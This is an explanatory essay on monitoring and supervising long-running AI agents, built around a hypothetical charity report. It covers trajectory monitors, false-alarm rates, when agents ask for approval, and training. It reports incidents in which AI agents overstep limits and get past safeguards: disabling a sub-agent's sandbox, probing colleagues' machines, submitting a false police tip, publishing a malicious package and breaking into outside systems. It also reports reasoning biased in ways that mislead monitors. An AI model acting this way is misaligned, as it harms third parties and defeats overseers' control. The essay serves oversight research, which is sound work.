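The email to the chair of trustees passed every permission check, even though the run's history showed that the director had refused to approve the registration. A monitor is software, often another language model, that follows an agent's work and can raise an alert or stop the agent. A monitor that had read the refusal could have held the email back.

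### How acceptable steps add up

Suppose the charity's report gives the average wait for a rare disease in one region as 20 weeks, across 40 patients. An appendix leaves out the region's smallest hospital and gives the average as 19 weeks, across 38 patients. The director's rule against printing anything based on fewer than ten patients allows both figures. But a reader can subtract the total waits, 722 weeks from 800, and find that the two patients at the smallest hospital waited an average of 39 weeks, which is the sort of figure the rule was meant to keep out.

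A check on either table alone would find nothing wrong. To see the problem, a monitor needs the objective, including the reason for the ten-patient rule, and the history of the run, because the first table is already in the draft when the agent writes the second. It also needs some estimate of where the work is heading, so that it can flag the problem while the agent is still planning the appendix.

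*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents RGE, a monitor built on this principle. During a run, RGE estimates whether the steps so far still match the task the user authorised, judging the agent's role, goal and evidence separately. A language model turns the task and each step into structured descriptions, and fixed rules then update the level of trust and decide whether to intervene. An auditor can replay the decisions afterwards.

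A simple way to combine weak evidence is to keep a running total, as factory inspectors do when a machine may be slipping out of adjustment. Let *x*(*t*) be a suspicion score for action *t*, and let *a* be an allowance for ordinary work. The total is

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *a*)

If *a* = 0.2 and every action scores 0.3, the total rises by 0.1 per action and reaches an alarm level of 2 after 20 actions. A rule that stops only actions scoring above 1 would never trigger. Raising the alarm level to 4 would reduce false alarms, but the alarm would take 40 actions to trigger.

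### OpenAI's pause and replay

OpenAI had to build a monitor for whole runs after limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model did things that the company's existing tests hadn't revealed, including the unwanted GitHub posting. In one run, it also got around a check that examined actions individually. OpenAI paused internal access, and in July 2026 it described the changes it had made before restoring limited access.

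The new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops and checks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. OpenAI says the question to ask is "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI says all the ones they missed were low-severity. It gives no detection rate, so "considerably more" could mean half or nearly all. A replay also doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and OpenAI couldn't recreate each environment perfectly.

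OpenAI describes three of the misses. In one, the model started a second coding agent with its approvals and sandbox switched off, which the job didn't require. In another, it found that a resource had disappeared and began connecting to other machines under its user's name, then tried and failed to reach machines belonging to other employees. In the third, its commands kept hanging, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out.

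These incidents may be minor for safety, but they matter for tracking whether an agent keeps to its objective. Nobody had asked the model to explore colleagues' machines, and the kill command did no damage only because it failed to run. The charity's director would want to hear about similar behaviour even if it had done her no harm.

OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is mildly reassuring, though OpenAI could have missed some cases.

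### Why most alerts can be false

Imagine 1,000 runs, of which 2% depart from their objective. A monitor detects 90% of the departures and wrongly flags 5% of the sound runs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departing runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All runs | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts are real, or about 27%. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that depart, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-flag rate, then

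share of alerts that are real = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Perfect detection would raise the share of flags that are real departures only to 29%, while halving the false flags would raise it to 42%. When departures are rare, a principal who wants flags worth reading should usually reduce the false ones first.

Departures may be much rarer than 2%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). At a rate of 0.01%, the same monitor would raise about 50,000 alerts per million completions, and only 90 would be real. The true rate could be higher than reported because the figure excludes whatever the monitoring missed.

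Published scores can hide this problem. He and colleagues tested RGE on runs from three areas: operating a computer, answering financial questions and controlling access to intensive-care records. With the two larger language models, it scored above 93% on F1 in each. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are real) with recall (the share of departures caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

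Precision depends on how common departures are in the test. The monitor in the table above would have an F1 of about 92% if half the runs departed, but only 41% if 2% did. He et al. also report "benign coverage" of at least 95.8%. If that means the share of sound runs the monitor doesn't flag, up to 4.2% of sound runs would trigger false alarms. With 2% of runs departing, about two-thirds of alerts could then be false, even if the monitor caught every departure.

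People who see frequent false alarms might also start dismissing real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, which let flawed environments stay in use longer. If reviewers wrongly dismissed six of the 18 real alerts in the example, the system would catch only 12 of the 20 departures, even though the monitor had flagged 18.

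Checking each action adds up in another way. If a check wrongly stops one sound action in 1,000, the chance that it interrupts a sound run of 200 actions at least once is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

For the charity's 300 actions, the chance of wrongly interrupting a sound run would be about 26%. To interrupt no more than 5% of sound 200-action runs, the check could wrongly stop only about one action in 3,900. These figures assume that errors are independent. If the monitor repeatedly flags the same harmless behavior, fewer runs are interrupted, but the affected runs are interrupted many times.

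### When should the monitor check?

A monitor can follow every action and still save its full comparison with the objective for certain moments. The options have different weaknesses:

| When it checks | Example from the charity's run | What it is good at catching | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | Every 60 actions | Slow drift with no clear turning point | An irreversible action between checks |
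| At events | Before the agent uses a new tool, opens a new class of data or changes its subgoal | A departure that starts with a visible change | Drift that uses the same tools and data |
| At milestones | When the agent settles on a dataset or completes the ranking | A finished piece of work that doesn't serve the objective | Nothing obvious, but it may find the problem after hours of wasted work |

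The check-interval formula can set the spacing for the first kind, but unlike event checks, it can't identify which actions need a check before the agent takes them. For the charity, opening a file of patient-level records for the first time should trigger a check even if the last check was only two actions ago.

Milestone checks give the monitor something definite to compare with the brief. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* warns that verification just before an agent declares its task complete can reveal a departure only after the agent has done much of the work. A milestone should therefore come just before work that depends on it. For example, if a dataset starts measuring time too late, little work is wasted if the monitor finds this before the agent has matched 150 hospital codes to the dataset.

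A run can also combine these checks. If the charity's run had five interval checks, eight event checks and four milestone checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, they would interrupt about 16% of sound runs. Running the same check on all 300 actions would interrupt 95%.

A changed subgoal is the hardest trigger to detect, because the agent may not report it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that could help. After the agent chooses an action but before the action runs, the monitor adds it to a graph of the run and to a sequence of problem-solving phases, then uses fixed algorithms to look for drift. In the charity's case, the monitor would show a return from writing to searching as a change of phase, even if the agent hadn't recorded a new subgoal. But the new search might be sensible, and the pattern of actions alone can't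 show whether a dataset measures the right thing.

### How long can a departure go unnoticed?

A monitor could eventually detect 90% of departures and still be too late to prevent any harm. Delay therefore needs to be measured separately, from when the agent departs from its objective to when someone stops it. There is a second delay before the people affected find out.

Anthropic published a review of unintended actions by its Claude models on 9 October 2026. The company had first examined cybersecurity tests, then extended the search to tests on the live web and to internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, most of the behaviour involved working around a restriction when the model couldn't finish its task as given, and many cases began with unclear or impossible tasks.

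ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports a case that closely resembles the one with the charity's registration form. A site required agreement to its data terms, and Claude Mythos 5 used one of the site's own applications to complete the agreement step and then accessed the data.

The clearest evidence on delay comes from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a made-up tip from someone who claimed to have seen a person "matching the description", though the page described no suspect. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* gives the dates that, according to the police, Anthropic supplied:

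| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it and stops the testing process | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic notifies the police | 7 October | 81 |

ITmedia reports that the notification came on 8 October, after technical checks. The tip did little harm because the police site flagged it as spam and it never reached investigators. But that safeguard belonged to the police, and the process that produced the tip wasn't stopped for 72 days.

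Another departure went unnoticed for longer. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to outside systems in January 2026, and that Anthropic didn't find out until August. Anthropic had already reviewed 141,006 test sessions and described three other incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but the review had missed the set of transcripts that included the January session.

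A monitor's overall detection rate is its detection rate on the runs it reads multiplied by the share of runs it reads. If it catches 90% of the departures in those runs but reads only one run in ten, it catches 9% of all departures. Before these incidents, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

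Scanning everything creates a different burden, because someone or something must sort the flagged transcripts. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents again. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 85 years of full-time work to read those 9.2 million. The flags weren't all false alarms, since the first scan was looking for internet access rather than misconduct.

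Anthropic now also uses a classifier that intervenes during high-risk evaluations. If it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, for instance, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor that reviews the run without pausing the agent responds after a delay. If a review takes 30 seconds and the agent acts every five seconds, the agent takes six more actions before the review is finished.

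The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's detection and blocking tools stopped every case from the October review in testing. But Anthropic already knew about those cases. Even if there had been 20 independent and representative cases, blocking all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic has sensibly cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards work reliably.

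### When the monitor makes the same mistake

If the charity's agent measures "waiting time" from when the hospital accepts a referral, a monitor that uses the same definition will approve the wrong dataset at every check.

A monitor is less likely to catch an agent's misreading if it tends to make the same mistake. Suppose an agent misreads an ambiguous brief in 20% of runs. If the monitor also misreads it 20% of the time, independently of the agent, both will be wrong in 4% of runs. If the monitor repeats the agent's misreading 80% of the time, both will be wrong in 16%. Adding more checks doesn't help if they share an error. Five independent checks that each missed 10% of departures would all miss the same departure only once in 100,000, but if all five use the same wrong definition, they will all pass a report that meets it.

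The false murder tip shows how a gap in the instructions can have the same effect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report on the model's instructions. They banned signing in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal information and making destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that compared the run only with that list could have found no breach. To flag the tip, it would have needed either a further rule that the exercise should not put invented information in front of real people, or a definition of destructive submissions that covered false police tips.

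A monitor can also pick up a false belief about the environment from the prompt. In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Its preliminary finding is that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that fit this belief. A monitor with the same prompt and no other evidence could make the same mistake. Anthropic therefore recommends giving monitors the network activity as well as the model's thinking and actions, along with an explicit statement of what is in scope.

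Fixed rules are only a partial solution. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* favours them because a language model that both judges a run and suggests corrections can base its advice on its own biased judgement. Rules give the same answer each time, but RGE still relies on a language model to describe the task before the rules apply. If that description sets the wrong starting point, the rules will enforce it every time.

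The charity could reduce the overlap by giving the monitor the director's original brief instead of the agent's summary of it. The monitor could also write down its definition of a wait before seeing the agent's work, so that any difference between the two definitions would be visible. A monitor built on a different model might help too, although models trained on similar text may misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. The brief could also include an example, such as a patient who was referred on 1 March and treated on 1 June and counts as waiting three months. Both models would then have less to interpret.

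### Can a monitor rely on the agent's stated reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can learn a lot from reading it. In the run that got round OpenAI's check, the model said it was doing so, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

But a lack of such statements is much weaker evidence that a run is sound. Suppose that 20 runs in 1,000 depart from the objective, and that the reasoning contains an apparent admission in 12 of them and in ten of the 980 sound runs. An apparent admission then raises the probability of a departure from 2% to 55%. Eight of the 978 runs without one have still departed, so the lack of one lowers the probability only from 2% to 0.8%.

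An agent may also fail to report a departure because it doesn't know it has made one. If it has misread the brief, it may explain accurately what it is doing and still conclude that it is on course. Anthropic's reading of the transcript in the Philadelphia case is that Claude seemed to be producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis could change its view.

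Training can also make stated reasoning less informative. If developers reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. When it added a monitor to its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

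The charity's monitor should therefore compare the agent's reasoning with records the agent didn't write. If the agent writes in its reasoning that "the detailed tables are public" but the browser log records that it ticked a box to accept a licence, the log is better evidence of what it did in the charity's name.

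## When should an agent stop and ask?

The director's brief doesn't specify whether the trustees care more about the mean wait or the median. A monitor can't settle this by comparing the charity's report with the brief, and copying the brief word for word after every compaction won't settle it either.

Escalation means that the agent pauses and asks its principal to make a decision. It lets the agent check what the objective is now, while other checks examine the agent's work. Stored instructions record what the director wanted when she wrote them, for the situations she had thought of. If the trustees decide on the second day to open the service in three regions instead of two, the agent can find out only from her.

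### When a question is worth its cost

An agent should ask when the expected loss that the answer would avoid is greater than the cost of the interruption and the delay. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's preferred choice isn't what the principal wants, *H* the loss if it isn't, and *c* the cost of asking. The earlier rule for checking irreversible actions, *pH* > *c*, assumed that the check always catches a mistake. People sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so let *q* be the probability that asking corrects a wrong choice. Without a question, the expected loss is *pH*. With one, it is *c* + (1 − *q*)*pH*. Asking is therefore better when

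*qpH* > *c*

Suppose the agent has to decide whether to order the report's chapters alphabetically or by length of wait. It must also decide whether to publish the ranking. The director has told it to do so on the charity's website once the ranking is complete, but one region's figure is still an estimate, and she might not call that complete. If she objects after newspapers have copied the ranking, she could spend 30 hours dealing with the consequences. With invented numbers, the two choices compare as follows:

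| | Chapter order | Publishing the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the agent is wrong (*p*) | 30% | 20% |
| Loss if it is (*H*) | 3 minutes | 1,800 minutes |
| Chance that asking corrects it (*q*) | 90% | 90% |
| Expected loss avoided (*qpH*) | 0.8 minutes | 324 minutes |
| Cost of asking (*c*) | 4 minutes | 34 minutes, including delay |

The agent should pick a chapter order and move on, because even if that order were certain to be wrong, rearranging the chapters would take less time than asking. It should ask before publishing unless the chance of an objection is below about 2%.

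The rule only covers choices within the agent's authority. If the brief forbids an action, the agent has to ask or not take it, regardless of the calculation's result.

A harder problem is that the agent supplies *p*. An agent that has misread the brief may be confident in a choice it should ask about. The harness should therefore make the agent ask before it takes a few kinds of action, such as publishing anything, however sure it is.

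### Do agents that ask stay within their limits?

In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted their principal before completing the task. Zhang and colleagues found such consultations in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs with a consultation and 21.6% of runs without one. A clear gap remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work.

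The agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a violation rate of 8%, and half are hard, with a rate of 30%. If agents ask in 45% of the easy runs and 18% of the hard ones, and the questions have no effect, the violation rate will still be 14% in runs with a question and 21% in runs without. The adjustment covered broad domains such as travel and finance, but not the difficulty of each task.

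Many of the questions also came too late. In 313 runs, the agent both asked a question and overstepped, and in 214 of them (68%) its first question came after its first overstep. Excluding those 214 runs would make the comparison unfair, since an agent that oversteps at its second action has hardly had time to ask. It would cut the violation rate among runs with a question to about 5%.

The simulated principal was also unusually good at answering. It always replied, refused every overstep the agent proposed, and dealt separately with each part of a message that combined an acceptable plan with a forbidden one. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats the gap as a benefit of asking. An experimenter could also remove the tool for asking from a random half of the runs and see whether violations rise.

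### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled delegated work in a way its user didn't expect. The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories, three of which bear directly on when to ask:

| Failure | Reports | Share of all failures |
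|---|---|---|
| The agent did work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| It took a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| It asked when it should have carried on | 81 | 1.2% |

Complaints that an agent failed to ask outnumber complaints that it asked needlessly by more than three to one. But like the figures from the 695 recorded incidents, these are shares of failures, not of agent runs. The posts come from eight communities, several of them devoted to coding tools, and people tend to post about what upset them, so they are more likely to report a deleted database than an unnecessary question.

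Users could also underreport cases where an agent should have asked but didn't, since they have to notice what the agent did before complaining about it. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who expected the failures they rated as more serious to be harder to notice. They rated needless asking among the least serious, at 1.9 out of 5. How often a failure appeared on Reddit barely correlated with how many of these users had experienced it, although only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

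### What people do when an agent asks

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people answer when an agent asks. In August 2026, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

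One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model refers some | Own standing rules |
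|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for private information would have blocked all of those actions without blocking anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule, though they couldn't have known in advance that it would block only overreach.

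Approving an overreach isn't necessarily a mistake, because a principal can extend her agent's authority. About nine in ten people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and they may have been glad of it. But some approvals contradicted what people had said they wanted. In the standing-rules group, prompts appeared for 56 overreaching actions that participants had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

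After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference in blocking between the first and third groups remained statistically reliable. Yan had also assigned the later recruits only to the third group, but the original random sample gave a similar result. The experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more when asked. Perhaps they felt their rules had already done the screening. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made all three groups more relaxed.

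### When approval becomes a habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

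As the director gets used to being asked, *q* in the asking rule falls, so each needless question makes a later, important one less useful. With *q* = 90%, the question about publishing avoids an expected loss of 324 minutes. At 17% it avoids 61, and at 5% only 18, which is less than the 34 minutes the question takes. If the director's approval no longer means much, the agent should leave the ranking unpublished until she has time to look at it properly, rather than publish it without asking.

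Anthropic used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might read more carefully when their own database is at risk.

A classifier can stop an action but can't find out what the user wants. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

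People may think more carefully about larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Plans may simply be wrong more often than commands, but the director would probably still do better reviewing one plan for collecting the data than approving 50 downloads.

As users gain experience, they seem to shift from approving an agent's actions to interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to around 9%.

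Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That fits the data, but people who review each action before it runs can refuse it at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Those who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. This kind of supervision also requires someone to watch the agent, and the charity's director isn't doing that.

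The same study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation for an action. The study can't show whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), some of which Claude could presumably have asked for.

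### When nobody is there to answer

The director answers questions once a day, so if a question comes up at a random time, the agent waits 12 hours on average for an answer. If the question comes up after her last check before the deadline, she can't answer it in time. The agent should therefore try to foresee its questions at the start. If it asks about means and medians on the first morning, it may still have two days to collect the figures she prefers.

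The fuller brief already tells the agent to continue with other work while it waits, which keeps *c* low. The agent can also make a reversible choice provisionally and label it as provisional in the draft. But it must not treat silence as permission for an action outside its limits. If it writes "I'll register tonight unless you object", the director might not read the message until the next day.

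In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent has no way to ask anyone, the harness ends the run. This is safe, but the charity could lose a night's work because of one registration form. A less drastic rule would end only the search for the detailed tables and let the agent continue the draft.

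The director can also settle some questions before she leaves. She could write, "If you can't find medians for all 12 regions, rank them by mean and explain this to the trustees." Unlike an "ask" rule, this lets the agent continue at three in the morning without waiting for her. The harness should keep her answers on file, as in the ten-day campaign.

### What a question can hide

A principal may approve a request without noticing the part that matters. Suppose the agent writes to the director:

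> I've found detailed tables that would fill the gaps for three regions. Shall I set up access and add them?

She wants the gaps filled, so she agrees. But she has also agreed to "set up access", which means accepting a licence in the charity's name. The simulated principal in AuthorizationBench would have answered the two parts separately, but a busy person may not notice that the request has two parts. This can happen without the agent trying to deceive her. After spending hours on the gaps, it treats the licence as a minor step towards filling them.

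A better question asks for one decision and starts with the consequence:

> The site requires me to accept a licence in the charity's name, and we couldn't withdraw from it for a year. The tables would replace our estimates for three regions but probably wouldn't change the top two. May I accept? If I don't hear from you, I'll keep the estimates and label them.

The agent still controls the wording of its question, so the harness should attach the licence and the form the agent proposes to submit. Anthropic deals with the same problem by removing the agent's messages from what its classifier reads, so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The director needs some explanation to choose, but she can check it against the attachments.

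Clear wording may not be enough. People in Yan's experiment approved much of the overreach even though the prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. It might help to state whether the original request called for the action, which would make the lounge pass look less like part of the trip.

The agent also has to apply the answer only to the question it asked. If the director replies "yes, go ahead", it should record that she approved this licence on this site. Otherwise a later session could find her reply in the file and treat it as permission to accept the next licence.

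## Can training make an agent hold its objective and still accept changes to it?

The director's approval of one licence stays limited to that licence only if the model treats it that way. Files, reminders and monitors act on a model from outside, but developers can also train the model itself. Training affects how firmly an agent keeps to its objective and how readily it gives that objective up when its principal changes her mind.

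### Why rewarding success can teach an agent to ignore limits

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only whether the agent finished the task, an agent that finds a way past a login page gets full marks, while one that stops there and reports the problem scores zero, the same as one that did nothing.

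Suppose an agent is stuck on a training task, and there is a 20% chance that nobody could finish it without breaking a limit. If the task is possible, persisting within the limits works half the time. Getting round the limit works 90% of the time either way. With these invented numbers, and a score of 1 for full marks, the agent's average scores would be:

| What the grader rewards | Stop and report | Persist within limits | Get round the limit |
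|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing, by any route | 0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| The same, but on impossible tasks only an honest report | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| The same, with no reward for workarounds on any task | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| The same, with 40% of tasks impossible | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |

Rewarding honest reports on impossible tasks isn't enough, because workarounds still earn reward on the other tasks. If workarounds never earn reward, the agent does best by persisting within its limits. But if developers make too many tasks impossible, stopping earns the most reward, and the agent learns to give up on work it had a fair chance of finishing.

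When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. To see what such faults can do, it deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 environments in which a model could cheat. Anthropic later put this version in a simplified simulation of a real incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This version attacked the simulated platform in 38% of runs, while none of the released Claude models tested did. The experiment shows that cheating in training can spread to breaking limits elsewhere. It used an unusually high concentration of bad tasks, so it doesn't show how much an ordinary share contributes.

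### Anthropic's analysis of its incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's machine. The prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope.

Anthropic named two problems. One is "biased reasoning", where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

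Claude Mythos 5 had read that an employee of a fictional company would install a software package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public site where programmers share Python code. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It tried many email providers, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and eventually registered an account and published the package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

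Throughout the incident, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The original had clearly recognised such evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. Part of that gap arises because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether the outputs were real, whereas the original could ignore the question. But in 72% of its actions, the original described the evidence as part of the simulation.

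Adding evidence that the systems were real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions. Anthropic added this evidence and replayed the run from the moment when the model was about to commit to the malicious package. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

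Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it took some action against the site about 69% of the time. The rate barely changed, to 67%, when a record showed that the business had existed for years. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7 responded to information about what it was authorised to do, but not to more proof that the target was real.

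The analysis also corrected Anthropic's first account, from July, which described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In that account, Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models, an internal one, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

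Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

### Teaching an agent to give up

The internal model had targeted other companies' systems only when its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that if a fault made the task impossible, the model could end it without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. The model then abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When Anthropic restarted the run from a later point, where the model was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

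An exit helps only if the agent can use it, though. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the set-up prevented it. It then broke into an outside system. Anthropic counted seven more attempts to give up during the run. The charity's agent has a simple exit because the director's brief lets it explain missing figures, but a harness that restarted it whenever it reported a gap would remove that exit.

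Anthropic has also built training tasks for this purpose. It takes an existing task, adds a legitimate obstacle that makes it impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It had a few such tasks ready when it trained Mythos 5, and made one version of the model with them and one without. Anthropic released the version trained without them because staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy.

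Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, an automated grader scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. Two versions were trained from a shared starting point that averaged about 5.2. The branch trained with more of these tasks improved to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 reached 4.1. The tasks may not account for all of this sizeable difference, because Anthropic also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions when it trained the released version, and that penalty gives a model another incentive to continue without asking.

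Anthropic found no single root cause. It saw mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, most often when the model argued that the tests wouldn't check something. If training had rewarded this habit, it should have become more common over time, but in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0%. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that flawed tasks contributed.

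In simulated versions of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly concluding that they were in a simulation, so these rates are hard to apply to real work. Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate the original incidents independently.

### Remembering a limit and keeping to it

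OpenAI addressed memory more directly in its work on its long-running model. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The company published no figures and didn't describe the training. The claim is believable, but outsiders can't tell whether the model stayed aligned for 50 more actions or 5,000, or whether it also got better at obeying limits it already remembered.

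Anthropic's replays suggest why memory may not be enough. Near the points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, Anthropic inserted a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, then varied how many turns the model took between the message and the action:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

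Three turns are a tiny fraction of a run with more than 1,800 actions, and the reminder was still in the prompt. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. The replays began mid-attack, so the reminder had to overcome a long history of bad behaviour. Its effect might last longer in an agent that was following its objective. But the charity's harness should still repeat the rule about licences when the agent opens a form, even if the rule is already at the top of the prompt.

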